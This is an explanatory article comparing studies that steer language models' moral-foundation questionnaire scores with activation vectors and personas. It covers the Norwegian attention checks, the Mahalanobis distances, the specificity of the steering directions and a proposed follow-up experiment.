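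Another test gives some evidence of a more specific effect. The team built a direction from the difference between care and authority violations, chose the layer using the MFQ-2, and then gave the steered models two other measures. On one of these, a questionnaire about personal values, 64 of 84 results moved as predicted, such as towards more concern for others' welfare and less for tradition. The 84 results overlap because some scores are averages of others, but the pattern is still hard to explain by a general preference for high ratings.

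The direction was less successful on politics. Steering towards care should have made the models describe themselves as more liberal, but only 4 of the 14 did, while 4 didn't change and 6 became more conservative. When Yuan and colleagues assigned foundations through prompts, political scores moved as expected for every foundation, although their study used different models and a 62-item test rather than one question.

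The steered models only rated statements or chose from a list of answers. Yu and colleagues describe the MFQ-2 results as control over "moral behavior", but a model steered to rate loyalty statements higher might still give the same advice as before about whether to report a friend's mistake. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because questionnaires and vignettes already disagree for unsteered models.

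### The attention check in the Norwegian study

Andersen and Dichas compared steering with prompting on the same models and questionnaire. They gave the Norwegian MFQ-30 to six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights and compared the results with those of 1,282 Norwegian respondents. Like Yu and colleagues, they calculated ratings from the probabilities of the possible answers.

They first used the questionnaire's two control items to check whether the models were responding to the content. Attentive people should rate one item low and the other high. A model passed if it had at least a 92.2% probability of answering both correctly, which is the share of human respondents who did.

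Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B passed the check, while two Norwegian models and a small Qwen2.5 model failed. One of the Norwegian models had answered "1" to almost everything until the researchers added the Norwegian word for "Answer:" to the end of the prompt. Without the check, the failing models' flat profiles would have been mistaken for human ones.

The researchers then reversed the scale, so that 1 meant the highest rating. Qwen3-8B's chance of passing fell from 99% to 30%, which suggests the model had been responding partly to the position of the numbers. For the other two passing models, they averaged the results from both scale orders.

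### Mahalanobis distance and the Norwegian persona

To measure how far a model was from the Norwegian average, Andersen and Dichas used the squared Mahalanobis distance:

*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is the model's five scores, *μ* is the human averages, and Σ describes how much people's scores vary and how they vary together. A gap between the model's scores and the human averages counts as small if people often differ from each other in the same way.

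For example, care and fairness scores correlate at 0.61 in the Norwegian sample. Considering only these two foundations, *d*² is 2/(1 + 0.61) = 1.24 for a model one standard deviation above average on both, and 2/(1 − 0.61) = 5.13 for a model one standard deviation above average on care and one below on fairness. The individual gaps are the same size in both cases, but the second combination is much rarer among people.

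The main persona described an adult Norwegian from a web panel who grew up in a Nordic welfare society. It didn't name any foundations. The last column of the table gives the ordinary distance, which is the square root of *d*².

| Model | *d*² without persona | *d*² with persona | Reduction in *d*² | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3.65 | 2.05 | 44% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.26 | 2.37 | 62% | 38% |
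| Qwen3-8B (one scale order) | 11.59 | 2.69 | 77% | 52% |

The persona clearly helped, but the 44–77% improvement is measured in squared distance, which makes it look larger than it is. With five foundations, the human respondents' average *d*² is about 5, so even without the persona Gemma was closer to the Norwegian average than a typical Norwegian is.

The scale order mattered about as much as the persona. Reversing it lowered Gemma's *d*² by 48%, from 5.42 to 2.80. Averaging the results from the two orders is a sensible precaution, but we can't tell whether the average is more accurate than either result alone.

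The persona may also have succeeded because of its wording. It described the respondent as having a moderate moral outlook typical of Norwegians, which could have pulled extreme ratings towards the middle even if the model used no knowledge of Norway. It also described the respondent as answering "honestly and attentively", and this instruction alone might explain why Qwen3-8B's pass rate on the reversed scale rose from about 30% to 98% with the persona. Testing a persona with the same instructions but a different nationality would help to separate these effects.

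Personas based on the theory had much larger effects. The researchers compared a persona that emphasised protecting individuals with one that emphasised loyalty and tradition. On a scale from 6 to 36, the two relevant groups of scores differed by an average of 10 to 16 points, depending on the model.

### Activation addition with one pair of sentences

Andersen and Dichas used activation addition, which can build a steering direction from a single pair of sentences. One sentence expressed deep loyalty to family, group and country, and the other described betraying all three without hesitation. The researchers averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each sentence at layer 15 and subtracted the betrayal average from the loyalty average. They added five times this difference at every token of the questionnaire prompt, or subtracted it to steer towards betrayal.

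The two Qwen3 models stopped distinguishing between the foundations. When they were steered towards loyalty, all five of their scores were within 0.13 points of each other. Gemma's scores are more informative. The row before the human averages is half the difference between the two steered profiles.

| Gemma 4 E4B | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
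| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Effect of the sign | −1.5 | −1.4 | +2.4 | +2.5 | +2.2 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 |

Steering in either direction flattened the scores, lowering the two high ones and raising the three low ones. Loyalty rose slightly even when the researchers steered towards betrayal. The flattening probably comes from disturbing the model too much.

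Once the flattening is removed, the effect of the sign is small but makes sense, because steering towards loyalty instead of betrayal raises the binding foundations and lowers the individualizing ones. But authority changes as much as loyalty, so the direction doesn't isolate loyalty. The near-overlap of loyalty and authority in the Reddit test also suggests this.

Steering towards betrayal also lowered Gemma's *d*² from 5.42 to 1.87, so a damaged profile came out closer to the Norwegian average. A low *d*² alone therefore does not show that steering worked.

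### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of the method.

| | Yu and colleagues | Andersen and Dichas |
|---|---|---|
| Source of each direction | More than 200 violations against 216 unconventional acts | One pair of first-person sentences |
| Layer | Best of all layers | Layer 15 |
| Strength | Up to 20% of typical vector length | Five times the raw difference |
| Tokens changed | Last one | All of them |
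| Outcome | Score for the target foundation | All five scores and *d*² |
| Language | English | Norwegian |

A direction built from a single pair of sentences is noisy. The loyalty sentences, for example, also differ in how pleasant they are, and the direction will include that difference. Averaging over hundreds of vignettes removes the quirks of individual sentences, but not differences that run through the whole set.

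The steering strength is another likely cause. Andersen and Dichas chose it by testing one of the Norwegian models that failed the attention check, then used it for all six. They don't give it as a fraction of vector length, so it may have been far above the range that Yu and colleagues considered safe. Layer 15 may also have been a poor choice for some models. In Yu and colleagues' MMLU tests, the selected layers ranged from 3 to 32.

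The outcome measured could alone account for much of the disagreement. Steering Gemma towards loyalty raised its loyalty score by 5.7 points, almost a full point per item. That would look like a success, and a larger one than most of those on the MFQ-2, if the researchers had reported only the loyalty score. It looks like a failure because they also reported the other four scores. We don't know how the models tested by Yu and colleagues would look in the same kind of table.

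### Testing whether steering is specific

Little other work steers moral foundations directly. *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (Tlaie, 2024) measured several models with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire but steered one of them towards ethical schools instead. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) steers a model's tendency to choose moral actions, and *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) steers how much context affects its judgements. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) derives its steering directions by contrasting stable and unstable moral reasoning.

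The most useful model for future work comes from Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They built one direction for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They then steered three models as they wrote answers to moral dilemmas, and used another language model to score every answer for both frameworks from 0 to 1. Their test compares the Kantian score under the two directions, does the same for the utilitarian score, and averages the results:

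specificity = ½ [*K*(*v*_K) − *K*(*v*_U) + *U*(*v*_U) − *U*(*v*_K)]

If the Kantian and utilitarian directions each raise both scores by 0.2, each seems to work when considered alone, but the specificity is zero.

In the main experiment, specificity stayed below 1/12 for every model and steering strength, and the two directions sometimes produced word-for-word identical answers. Prompts separated the frameworks clearly, raising the requested framework by 0.75 to 1 point relative to the other.

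Xu and Sun explain this by splitting each direction into a shared part and a specific part:

*v*_K = *s* + *d*, and *v*_U = *s* − *d*

The specific part *d* made up only 5–8% of each direction's squared length. The shared part *s* seems to represent a request to apply some ethical framework. Steering strongly along *d* alone worked better, reaching 25–40% of the effect of prompting before the answers deteriorated. The method can separate some concepts without removing *s*, such as an optimistic and a pessimistic tone.

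The directions that Yu and colleagues used for steering could have the same problem, because each contrasts a moral violation with a harmless act. All five could share a large component that represents moral wrongness in general. The problem may be less severe for foundations, because the average similarity of 0.26 that Reblitz-Richardson found is much lower than the overlap between the two ethical frameworks. But he used different models and built his directions differently.

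An experiment to settle the disagreement would use the same models, language and relative steering strength for every comparison. For each foundation, it would compare directions built from one pair of sentences, from vignettes contrasted with unconventional acts, and from vignettes contrasted with those for the other four foundations. Researchers would choose the layer using half the questionnaire items, test it on the other half, and repeat the same search with random directions.

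The main result would be a table of five steering directions, one for each foundation, by five foundation scores. A loyalty direction would count as specific only if it raised the loyalty score more than any other score. The table should also include personas for each foundation, to apply the same test to prompting.

The researchers should then ask the steered models for written advice on dilemmas where foundations conflict, such as whether to report a friend's mistake at work. Readers who don't know which direction was used could judge how much weight loyalty and fairness get in each answer. If the loyalty and authority directions produced indistinguishable advice, the directions themselves would be the problem, and choosing a better layer or strength would probably not fix it.
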